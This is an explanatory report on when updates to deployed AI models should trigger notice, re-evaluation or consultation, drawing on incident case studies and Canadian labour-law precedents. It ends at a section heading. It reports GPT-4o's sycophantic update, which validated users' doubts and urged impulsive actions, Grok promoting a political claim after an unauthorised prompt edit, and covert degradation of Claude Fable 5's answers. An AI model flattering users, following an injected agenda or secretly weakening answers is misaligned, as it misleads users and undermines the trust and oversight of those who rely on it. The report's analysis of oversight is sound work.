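# When a model update should count as a material change requiring notice and review

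## How deployed models change and what a notice rule contains

A material change is one important enough that a rule attaches a duty to it, which may be to tell someone, to test again, or to hear the people affected before going ahead. Makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already work under formal rules of this kind, but what counts as a material change to an AI model is still vague. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) observe in *Silent Updates* that lawmakers and standard-setters use phrases such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely tie them to a clear threshold in how a model behaves.

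The question arises because most people use large AI models as a hosted service. The model runs on the company's computers or a cloud firm's, and people reach it through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Users install nothing, so the company can change the service at any time. A user who asks the same question the next day and gets a different answer can hardly tell whether the model has changed or the difference is due to chance, since the same model often answers the same question in different words.

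### Three layers of change

The word "model" covers less than most users think. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the terms "AI model" and "AI system" badly confused. It proposes that a model consists of its architecture and its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface. The distinction has legal consequences because the EU AI Act gives separate duties to model providers and to providers and deployers of systems. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the material.

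Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer. Changes at the model layer alter the weights. A company may train the model further (post-training), distil it by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it, or quantize it by storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The model's name can stay the same through any of these changes. According to DeepSeek's public *Change Log* (2026), on 31 July 2026 the Chinese AI company replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-v4-flash" with one of the same architecture and size that had gone through new post-training. DeepSeek reported that the new model scored far higher on tests of agent work than the preview version of the company's larger model. Quantization is harder for customers to track. Of the seven hosting firms that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only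 Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model, so two customers who order the same open model from different hosts may receive different versions without knowing.

The system layer is everything around the weights that shapes an answer: the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before each conversation), the filters that flag or block requests, the tools and document searches available to the model, the routing that selects which model replies, and the computing budget for each reply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list several changes to this layer in ChatGPT. On 10 January 2026, the company shortened one model's "thinking time" on two settings after observing that users preferred faster replies. It mistakenly shortened it on the "Extended" setting as well, which users pick when they want depth, and restored that setting 25 days later,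 on 4 February. On 22 January, it rewrote another model's system prompt to make the default personality more conversational.

A company can publish a system-layer measure without making it visible to users. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model and told the user so. When users asked about building frontier AI, the model still replied, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answer and gave no sign of it, so a researcher who received a poorer answer had no way of knowing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed this practice in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the restriction visible.

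At the surface layer, the same company's products diverge. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt in its apps, but these updates do not apply to the API, according to its documentation page *System prompts*. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses only in some chats with web search turned off. DeepSeek's July update reached the API but not the app or the website. A customer or regulator who tests a model through one channel may therefore learn little about the other. None of the seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that offer both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version served its chatbot.

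A company can also swap models in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, it continued existing conversations on their successors. Anthropic's apps make a smaller switch when a filter flags a request to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, handing that request to an older model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the user sees a notice and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The filter may flag content the user didn't type, such as a file or a search result. In the API, this switching is off unless the customer configures it.

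### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

Developers who want stability request a snapshot, a fixed version of a model with an identifier that should always return that version. Others use an alias, a name that stays the same when the company changes which snapshot it points to. For instance, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to the model "gpt-5.6-sol". With an alias, customers get improvements without editing any code, but the company decides when each change happens.

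DeepSeek has repeatedly changed the model behind its alias "deepseek-chat". Abraham and Bucknall traced the alias through ten documented releases in nineteen months, from a version of DeepSeek-V2 on 17 May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025. The second release raised DeepSeek's score on a mathematics test from 55 to 71 per cent. The third merged the general model with a separate one for coding. In March 2025 DeepSeek changed the model's Chinese writing style to match another of its models, and in September 2025 it moved the alias twice within a week. A business that wrote "deepseek-chat" into its software at the start and never changed it would have used all ten releases. In April 2026 the alias pointed to a V4 model, and DeepSeek planned to retire the alias that July.

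A silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that alters its behaviour and that the company does not publicly disclose against a named version and date. This follows the working definition that Abraham and Bucknall used for their measurements. They also give a narrower definition, limited to changes that "materially" affect what users see, but applying it requires first deciding what is material. The ten moves of "deepseek-chat" were not silent under the working definition, because DeepSeek logged each with a version and a date. A name that looks like a version does not guarantee that users get that version. Since September 2026, DeepSeek has routed requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to its successor, V4.1 Flash, a change it also logged.

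Snapshots don't prevent every change in a deployed model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release and advised customers to use specific versions in their products. For newer models, every identifier is a snapshot with fixed weights. But Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that the request router, the safety filters and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word) can still change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. It lists such changes as the most likely cause when behaviour changes under a stable identifier. A notice rule triggered only by new model names would not cover them.

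### Whom notice, re-evaluation and consultation serve

Notice means telling affected people or an authority about a change, before or after it takes effect. It helps ordinary users judge how far to rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that people learn through use what kind of output to expect, when to trust it and where it is weak. After an update, their habits still fit the old version. A business that builds on the model also needs a version, a date and enough time to run its own tests before the change reaches its customers.

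Re-evaluation means running safety or performance tests again on the changed system. It mainly serves regulators and outside researchers, who treat published test results as evidence about the product in service, even though those results may no longer apply after an update. Abraham and Bucknall scored the disclosures of nine providers and found none that let an outsider confirm that the test results matched the product in service. Re-evaluation can also find unintended changes, which a provider cannot announce in advance. For example, OpenAI unintentionally cut "Extended" thinking, and testing each setting after the change might have revealed the cut.

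Consultation gives affected people or their representatives a chance to respond before a change is final. It matters most to people who cannot easily switch to another provider, such as employees whose employer has built their daily tasks around a model. Re-evaluation and consultation make up review. Both cost more than notice and can delay a release, so a rule-maker has reason to require them for fewer changes.

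### The parts of a notice rule

Labour law is a useful precedent because it has long set out when a firm must notify the people affected by a change in technology. The *Canada Labour Code* (1985) contains a complete notice rule, parts of which date back to 1972, and labour boards and arbitrators have had decades to argue over the wording of such rules. Anyone writing a notice rule has to answer the same seven questions.

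| Question | Answer in the Canada Labour Code | What a rule for model updates must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of change? | Equipment or material of a different nature or kind, and changes in working directly related to it | Weights alone, or also prompts, filters and routing |
| How large? | Likely to affect terms and conditions or security of employment | How much behaviour must shift, and in which respects |
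| Affecting whom? | A "significant number" of the employees under the collective agreement | Users, business customers or their workers, by headcount or by share |
| Measured against what? | What the employer used previously | The last version, the last tested version or the one the customer adopted |
| With which exemptions? | Notice given before the agreement, or an agreement with its own suitable provisions | Urgent security fixes, or changes approved in advance |
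| Leading to which duty? | Written notice 120 days ahead, and in some cases bargaining | A record, notice, re-evaluation or consultation |
| Enforced by whom? | The federal labour board, on the union's application | A regulator, a court or the customer under a contract |

The baseline, meaning the version an update is compared with, is one of the more important parts of a notice rule. If DeepSeek had owed its customers notice only of large changes, and each update had been compared only with the one before it, the model could have changed greatly over ten modest updates without any of them requiring notice.

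The Canadian rule also has two thresholds. An employer must give notice when a change is likely to affect a significant number of employees. The union can then ask the board for permission to reopen bargaining, which the board may grant only if the change is likely to affect those employees "substantially and adversely". Once the union has applied, the employer may not make the change until the board refuses or the bargaining process is complete. An employer who fails to give notice risks an order to halt the change for up to 120 days and to reinstate displaced workers with back pay. The duty to bargain has a higher threshold than the duty to give notice, and the low threshold for notice is easier to defend because notice alone does not permanently block a change.

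The Code also requires the employer to state the nature of the change, its date, the approximate number and type of employees affected and the likely effect on them, and to give reasons if the union asks. OpenAI's entry for its update of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 is less specific. It gives the date, describes the improvements in style that the company intended, and states that canvas, a feature for writing and coding, would no longer be available in that model. It does not estimate how many people used canvas.

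### The two errors of a threshold

A notice threshold can fail by missing a harmful change or by producing too many notices of trivial ones. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the second problem in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over a proxy statement, the document that companies send to shareholders before asking for their votes. A lower court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The justices thought this standard too low, because managers afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". They instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. To guard against the opposite error, they wanted doubts resolved in the shareholders' favour, since management controls what goes into the statement.

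Reducing the number of harmful changes a rule misses tends to increase the number of harmless ones it flags, and vice versa, because the two kinds overlap on any available measure. A new tone can alter almost every answer without hurting anyone, while a small adjustment to a filter can alter very few answers and hurt someone badly. Suppose a company makes 200 changes in a year, of which 10 would do harm. A high threshold might catch 4 of the 10, along with 6 harmless changes. If the regulator lowers the threshold until it catches 9, it might also catch 90 harmless ones. Readers would then open eleven notices for each one that mattered, and many would stop opening them. A better measure can reduce both errors at once. Dividing the duties so that weak evidence of harm requires only a log entry can do the same, which is part of the thinking behind Abraham and Bucknall's proposal for three separate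 triggers.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe the same dilemma from the user's side. Disclosing every change overloads people and disrupts their work, while disclosing none leaves them relying on a system they no longer understand. If updates stopped, the system would become less suited to its working conditions as they changed. The two propose disclosing changes above a threshold that depends on the user's role, since a clinician in acute care has no time for documentation that an auditor needs in full. They find the EU AI Act's "substantial modification" too coarse for this purpose because retraining can stay within what the law permits and still change how a doctor should interpret the output.

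Their point about roles is a reason not to set a single threshold for everyone. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. A rule based on the share of requests affected would not have required notice of them, and for nearly all users that would have been right. But the researchers whose work fell within that 0.03 per cent needed to know about the limits more than anything else about the model.

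## What unannounced or poorly tested updates have done

Between April 2025 and June 2026, three AI companies had to explain changes in their products after users complained. OpenAI had retrained a model, someone at xAI had rewritten a system prompt, and Anthropic had run faulty servers in one case and hidden a restriction in another. The cases differ in what a notice rule would have had to cover and in how much each company knew beforehand.

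### Retraining: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. CNN reported that when one user described stopping their medication and going on a "spiritual awakening journey", the model replied that it was proud of them. Researchers at The Future Society, a non-profit, cited the exchange in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* as a reason to watch updates more closely.

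The fault came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them.

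Before OpenAI released the update, its standard test sets gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test appeared to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each candidate model at length. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discourage it and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the good results against the unease of a few testers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

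By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users went from the new model to the new model with a corrective prompt, and then back to the old model.

OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be "fairly subtle", and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, whether subtle or not, and to list their known limitations. It also promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. Some users would be able to opt in to an "alpha" phase to try updates early.

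A rule requiring notice of any retraining would have covered this update, since OpenAI knew it was changing the weights, but a rule requiring notice only of changes the company expected to be large would probably have missed it. Even a prompt and honest notice might not have helped users much, because OpenAI didn't know the model had become sycophantic and would have described the change it intended, which was better use of feedback and memory.

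Re-evaluation would have found the fault only if somebody had thought to test for it. However, OpenAI's testers had disagreed with its measurements before the release. A rule could treat such a disagreement as a reason for more testing before release, but a company could avoid that duty by asking its testers fewer questions or not writing down their answers.

### Faulty servers: Claude in August and September 2025

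In August 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse, though Anthropic had not changed the model's weights or decided to change its behaviour. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the first bug to 5 August, when routing software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which misrouted far more requests. The share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

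The harm was also uneven. Once the router had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send the same user's follow-up messages there too. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share of misrouted requests to the same model peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. A rule requiring notice when, say, 1 per cent of requests were affected would not have applied during the first three weeks, although some people were getting bad answers repeatedly.

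The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. It sometimes discarded the most probable candidate for Claude's next word. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault.

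Anthropic gave several reasons why it took weeks to find the bugs. Its tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had trouble. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company had no clear way to connect them with that day's traffic change.

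InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported criticism from Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. He thought the most interesting thing was the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. His criticism is partly fair for a fault in choosing the next word, because engineers can check that step directly. But the compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so a test of that piece alone might have passed.

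Anthropic published its first detailed explanation on its status page on 9 September, 35 days after the first bug began. *Model output quality* (2025) named the affected models and dates and described the affected Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage". The postmortem, published eight days later, gave a figure of 16 per cent for one hour. The two statements are compatible, but a customer who had run an important job in that hour needed the second figure.

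A notice rule that applied only when a company decided to alter its model would not have covered any of this. Requiring advance notice of every server change would have covered it, but would also have produced countless notices about routine traffic management, none of which would have mentioned a fault that nobody had yet found. The rule would instead have had to require notice once the company found a decline in the quality of the answers customers received. Anthropic could not have given that notice on 5 August. By 29 August complaints had surged, but the company had not connected the surge to its own change that caused it. An internal log of every change, with dates and the traffic affected, would have made the connection easier to see. The company's remedies included quality tests that run continuously on the live service.

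The repair also changed the service. Anthropic replaced an approximate method of choosing words with an exact one and warned customers that they might want to readjust a sampling setting.

### A rewritten prompt: Grok in May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May 2025, someone changed that bot's system prompt, according to the company statement that Neowin reproduced. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, and it did so without citing any research or sources. In xAI's words, quoted by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that whoever made it had got round the existing review of prompt changes. It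 did not name the person.

The May incident was the second such episode in four months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalled that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources. Around the time of the May incident, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. Outsiders could not work that out without a public record of the prompt.

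The change involved no retraining, so a rule limited to changes in the weights, or to the computing power used in training, would not have applied. A snapshot's identifier would not have given any warning either, since it identifies only the weights. The rule would have had to cover the system prompt. Prompt changes are among the easiest to record, because prompts are short and comparing two versions shows exactly which words are new. In this case, the new words would have made the purpose of the change clear.

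It is harder to say whether xAI could have known. The company says it did not know what the change was for, although the person who made it did. A legal duty to give advance notice would have done little by itself, because someone who evades an internal review is unlikely to file a notice with a regulator.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and inviting comments on every change. It also added checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock. Publication helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. An employee who can bypass the review can presumably bypass the publication too, unless the bot is built to load its prompt from the public file. A rule-maker who wants a reliable record of prompts would therefore have to ask how the record is made, as well as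 whether one exists.

### A hidden restriction: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The complaints about Claude Fable 5 concerned a restriction that Anthropic had planned and described in writing before the release. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), preserves a long excerpt from the original wording of the company's safety document. According to the excerpt, Anthropic would weaken answers about building frontier AI by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it ran, or adding a small set of extra trained weights. It expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

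Researchers objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told followers he found it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Goldman reported both reactions. Howard's objection is directly relevant to notice, because a company has a reason not to tell competitors that it is giving them worse answers.

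Anthropic gave a practical defence of the secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard by rephrasing a refused request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff".

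When the company reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters, so the new openness probably inconvenienced some people with harmless requests. Still, researchers who see that a filter has wrongly flagged a request can rephrase it or use another model, but they may build on a weakened answer if they don't know it was weakened.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, now describes apps that switch models openly, as they do for other flagged requests, and an API that by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Its 11 June revision list records the change.

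A notice rule needs a baseline for comparison, but Fable 5 had the restriction from release, so there was no earlier version of Fable 5 to use. A rule limited to changes after release would have applied to the reversal, which improved matters, but not to the original restriction. To cover the restriction, a rule would have to compare the new model with the one customers were moving from, or with the service the company had led them to expect.

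Anthropic had designed the restriction, estimated its reach in advance, and disclosed it. That would have satisfied a rule that only required the company to publish the information somewhere, but users needed to be told about the restriction when it affected their answer.

### What advance testing and notice achieved in Claude Code

Three changes that Anthropic made to Claude Code after release, earlier in 2026, are a better test of what notice can do. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and causes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default "effort" level, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium, because some users had waited so long at the high setting that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March, it tried to save time by clearing the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug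 made the program clear it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, the company added a system prompt instruction that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Users complained for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) stressed that symptoms varied widely because the changes reached different groups of users at different times. Goldman later described the changes as quiet, which doesn't quite fit the first one, because Anthropic had explained the lower effort setting in a message inside the program.

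That message gave users a choice, since they could turn the effort back up, but most kept the new default. The company restored the old default on 7 April, after users said they would rather have the more intelligent setting and choose less effort for simple tasks. The notice did not prevent a change that many customers disliked, but it let them see the cause and object. The company could not have given advance notice of the 26 March bug, because human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed it.

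The prompt change of 16 April falls between these two cases. Anthropic knew which words it was adding, and several weeks of testing had shown no decline. One test showed a drop of 3 per cent only later, when the company removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic now intends to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. It has thus adopted a re-evaluation rule with no threshold for these prompts, which suggests that testing every prompt change is practical, at least for a large company and one product.

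### How often companies announce updates

These incidents drew attention because the updates went wrong, so they don't show how many updates go well. The Future Society's researchers studied routine updates by collecting 143 changelogs, the public notes in which a company lists what it has changed, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The changelogs covered October 2023 to January 2025, which works out to about nine a month across the five companies. Each company released only a handful of wholly new models in that period.

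The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm that can spread because so many people and products depend on the same model. They concluded that 61.1 per cent of the updates could increase this risk through new features, greater capabilities or wider distribution. Only 4.8 per cent focused on safety and security. Updated models scored an average of 10.2 per cent higher than at their first release on graduate-level questions and 32.3 per cent higher on mathematical reasoning.

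The larger share, 61.1 per cent, covers updates of a type that could raise risk. The researchers classified announcements and did not measure harm. Their examples of updates that should lead to a full risk assessment include a longer maximum answer for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and Google's Gemini app for the iPhone. The Gemini app brought an existing model to more people and may not have changed any of its answers. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the shares may be based on a count of separate changes within the changelogs.

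The 4.8 per cent also does not measure how much safety work companies do. They may adjust filters without announcing it, partly to avoid helping people get round them.

A study of changelogs also leaves out whatever companies don't announce. The Claude bugs of 2025 and the Grok prompt would not have appeared as updates, because no one at either company had approved a change in behaviour to write about. GPT-4o's sycophantic update might have been listed as a modest improvement in personality, and it could have got through under the researchers' proposal to treat minor improvements more lightly. The study does show that requiring a full review of every update that could conceivably affect risk would have covered most of the updates these companies announced.

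### The 2023 study of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early attempt to measure changes in behaviour, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On questions about whether a number was prime, with instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only yes or no. Over the same period, the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting stupider, but Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to call either model better or worse in general.

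The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that readers had confused behaviour with capability. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular one. Later training can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability mostly intact. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". On the coding test, the June version lost marks for adding text around its code, whether or not the code was correct.

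The 84 and 51 per cent scores come from a later, revised test in which Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of primes and composites. The June version called almost 99 per cent of the numbers composite, which explains its score of close to one half. The March result is harder to interpret because the revised study drew its composites at random, so many were even or ended in five and were easy to recognise. The critics had chosen composites with no small factors, and the March version could have been guessing on those while still scoring well on the revised test.

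The critics' distinction between capability and behaviour matters less for a notice rule than it did for the headlines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves stressed that a change in behaviour can break a product built on the model, and that it is little comfort to a customer that a different prompt would restore the lost ability. A rule that covered only lost or gained capabilities would miss such a change.

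A model's treatment of vulnerable people can change while its API name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in August and again in October. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that both tests used the same API name, an alias that can point to different model versions over time.

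## Which kinds of change count: machines, software and work methods

Retrained weights, faulty servers and rewritten prompts caused most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026. A notice rule would have covered each of these causes only if its definition of a change included it. Canada's Parliament wrote a definition of change in 1972, after a dispute about trains, and arbitrators soon had to decide whether similar wording in collective agreements covered software.

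### The railway dispute behind the Canadian rule

A steam locomotive needed servicing about every 125 miles, so railways built terminals at that spacing and train crews settled in the towns around them. A diesel locomotive could run up to 6,000 miles with little more than fuel and minor servicing. The Canadian National Railway (CN) therefore began sending trains through some terminals without stopping, which was called a "run-through". In 1964 it chose to do this at Nakina, in northern Ontario, where 91 of its employees lived. According to Mitchell in *The Problem Posed by Technological Change to Industrial Relations*, CN told the union on 14 September, planned to start on 25 October, and would have eliminated 50 jobs at Nakina by October 1966.

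Train crews booked off sick in protest on the weekend before the start, with about 3,000 off at the peak. Ehrlich and Russell (2003), in *Employment Security and Job Loss*, count 700 workers who walked out over Nakina and 2,114 over a similar plan for Wainwright, Alberta. Faced with a stoppage of CN's transcontinental trains, the federal government appointed a judge, Samuel Freedman, to investigate.

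The crews had no lawful way to resist. Under a Canadian collective agreement, the union and the employer did not bargain again until the agreement neared its end, and striking before then was illegal almost everywhere in the country. Meanwhile, the employer could change anything the agreement did not mention. In 1961 one of the rail unions had asked CN for a clause forbidding any "material change" in conditions of employment during a contract unless both sides agreed. A conciliation board sided with the company because the clause might "severely hamper" CN's management.

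Freedman reported in November 1965 that run-throughs made economic sense and that CN had acted within its rights, but he thought it should no longer have those rights. He said the railway should have to negotiate each run-through and, unless the union agreed to talk sooner, wait until the agreement came up for renewal. Critics complained that this amounted to a veto. Freedman answered that anybody negotiating a contract has a veto until the two sides agree, and that only using it irresponsibly was wrong.

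The government did not adopt his plan. A task force under H. D. Woods of McGill University objected in 1968 that an arbitrator would have to separate major changes from minor ones "without standards to guide him". Woods worried even more that the uncertainty would discourage managers from innovating. Ehrlich and Russell call the point about standards "sophistry", since later laws defined a major change. The later cases give Woods more support, because arbitrators with a written definition still disagreed about what it covered.

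Jean Marchand, the federal manpower minister, had suggested in 1967 that an arbitrator decide whether a change had altered working conditions so much that the existing agreement should in fairness count as void. This test would have defined the change by its effect on workers, whatever its cause. The law that Parliament passed in July 1972 considers the effect only if the change first meets a definition based on equipment. Mitchell, who headed legal services at the federal labour department, recalled that many unions supported the proposal without enthusiasm because the definition was so narrow. The Canadian Labour Congress, the national federation of unions, thought of technology mainly in terms of its consequences. In *Technological Change and the CLC*, its vice-president McCaffrey (1972) listed shift work, monotony, contracting out and the loss of skill among them.

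### Two conditions joined by "and"

Under section 51(1) of the Canada Labour Code (Government of Canada text, current to June 2026), a technological change must meet two conditions, which are joined by "and". Under paragraph (a), the employer must be introducing "equipment or material of a different nature or kind" from what it used before. Under paragraph (b), there must also be a change in how the employer carries on the work that is "directly related" to that equipment or material.

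A new machine that doesn't change the work does not qualify, and neither does a reorganisation without new equipment, however many people lose their jobs. Peirce (1987), in *Collective Bargaining Over Technological Change in Canada*, a study for the Economic Council of Canada, criticised the definition for excluding such reorganisations. The number of employees likely to be affected matters only if a change meets both conditions.

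The definition may not even cover Nakina. CN had begun buying diesels in the 1940s, and the run-through of 1964 was a new way of using locomotives it already had. A union could argue that the longer runs were directly related to the arrival of the diesels. CN could reply that it had introduced the diesels years earlier, and that better track, newer cabooses and two-way radios had also made the longer runs possible. AI companies, too, often change how they use a model some time after introducing it, as OpenAI did when it shortened the thinking time of a model already in ChatGPT.

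### Canada Post's phantom codes

Peirce collected the decisions of labour boards and arbitrators on technological change up to 1987. The case closest to a modern software update concerned Canada Post, whose machines sorted letters by postal code. The company invented "phantom" codes for letters without a proper code, such as R4R 4R4 for mail to Winnipeg. The machines could then sort those letters too, which removed one stage of hand sorting. The union argued in 1985 that this was a technological change and that Canada Post had broken their collective agreement by not giving 120 days' notice.

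The arbitrators in the postal cases were interpreting that agreement, not section 51(1), but its definition used similar terms. The definition listed equipment "different in nature, type or quantity", a related change in how the company processed mail, and any change in work methods affecting "one or more employees". It was unclear whether a change had to meet all of these conditions or only one.

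Arbitrator David Beatty ruled in 1978 that a change had to meet all the conditions. In March 1985, in another Canada Post case, Rodrigue Blouin decided that meeting one was enough. He reasoned that a change in the organisation of work can be as much a technological change as a new machine. He added that if the parties had wanted Beatty's meaning, they would have listed the conditions separately with an "and" after each. Section 51(1) is worded almost exactly that way, so Blouin's argument from the wording would not help a union that relied on the statute.

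Kenneth Swan, the arbitrator in the phantom codes case, followed Beatty. Canada Post had reprogrammed its machines and in some places added bins for the newly sorted mail. Swan did not regard this as new or modified equipment, so there was no technological change and the company owed no notice.

Swan admitted that the clause's wording was uncertain, but he had good reasons for his choice. He thought Beatty's ruling should have settled what the clause meant. Canada Post and its union had to plan around the clause, and by 1985 its meaning depended on which arbitrator heard the case. A union unhappy with Beatty's reading could try to bargain for different words.

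He also thought Blouin's reading would open "virtually every aspect of the management of the Post Office" to challenge under the clause. The last condition covered any change in work methods that affected even one employee. If that condition were enough by itself, a supervisor might have to wait 120 days to rearrange one sorter's tasks. Swan believed that applying the clause to changes that involved no technology "only trivialized" a protection the parties had written for technology. A union that receives notice of every new shift pattern also has a harder time spotting a notice of job losses.

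Swan's treatment of the program is the weaker part of his decision. A program controls what a computer-controlled sorting machine does, and after the reprogramming the machines did work that people had done by hand. Swan could have rejected Blouin's view that no new technology was necessary and still counted a new program as modified equipment. The union would then have won this case, and the supervisor could still have rearranged the sorter's tasks without notice.

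### Two Toronto libraries

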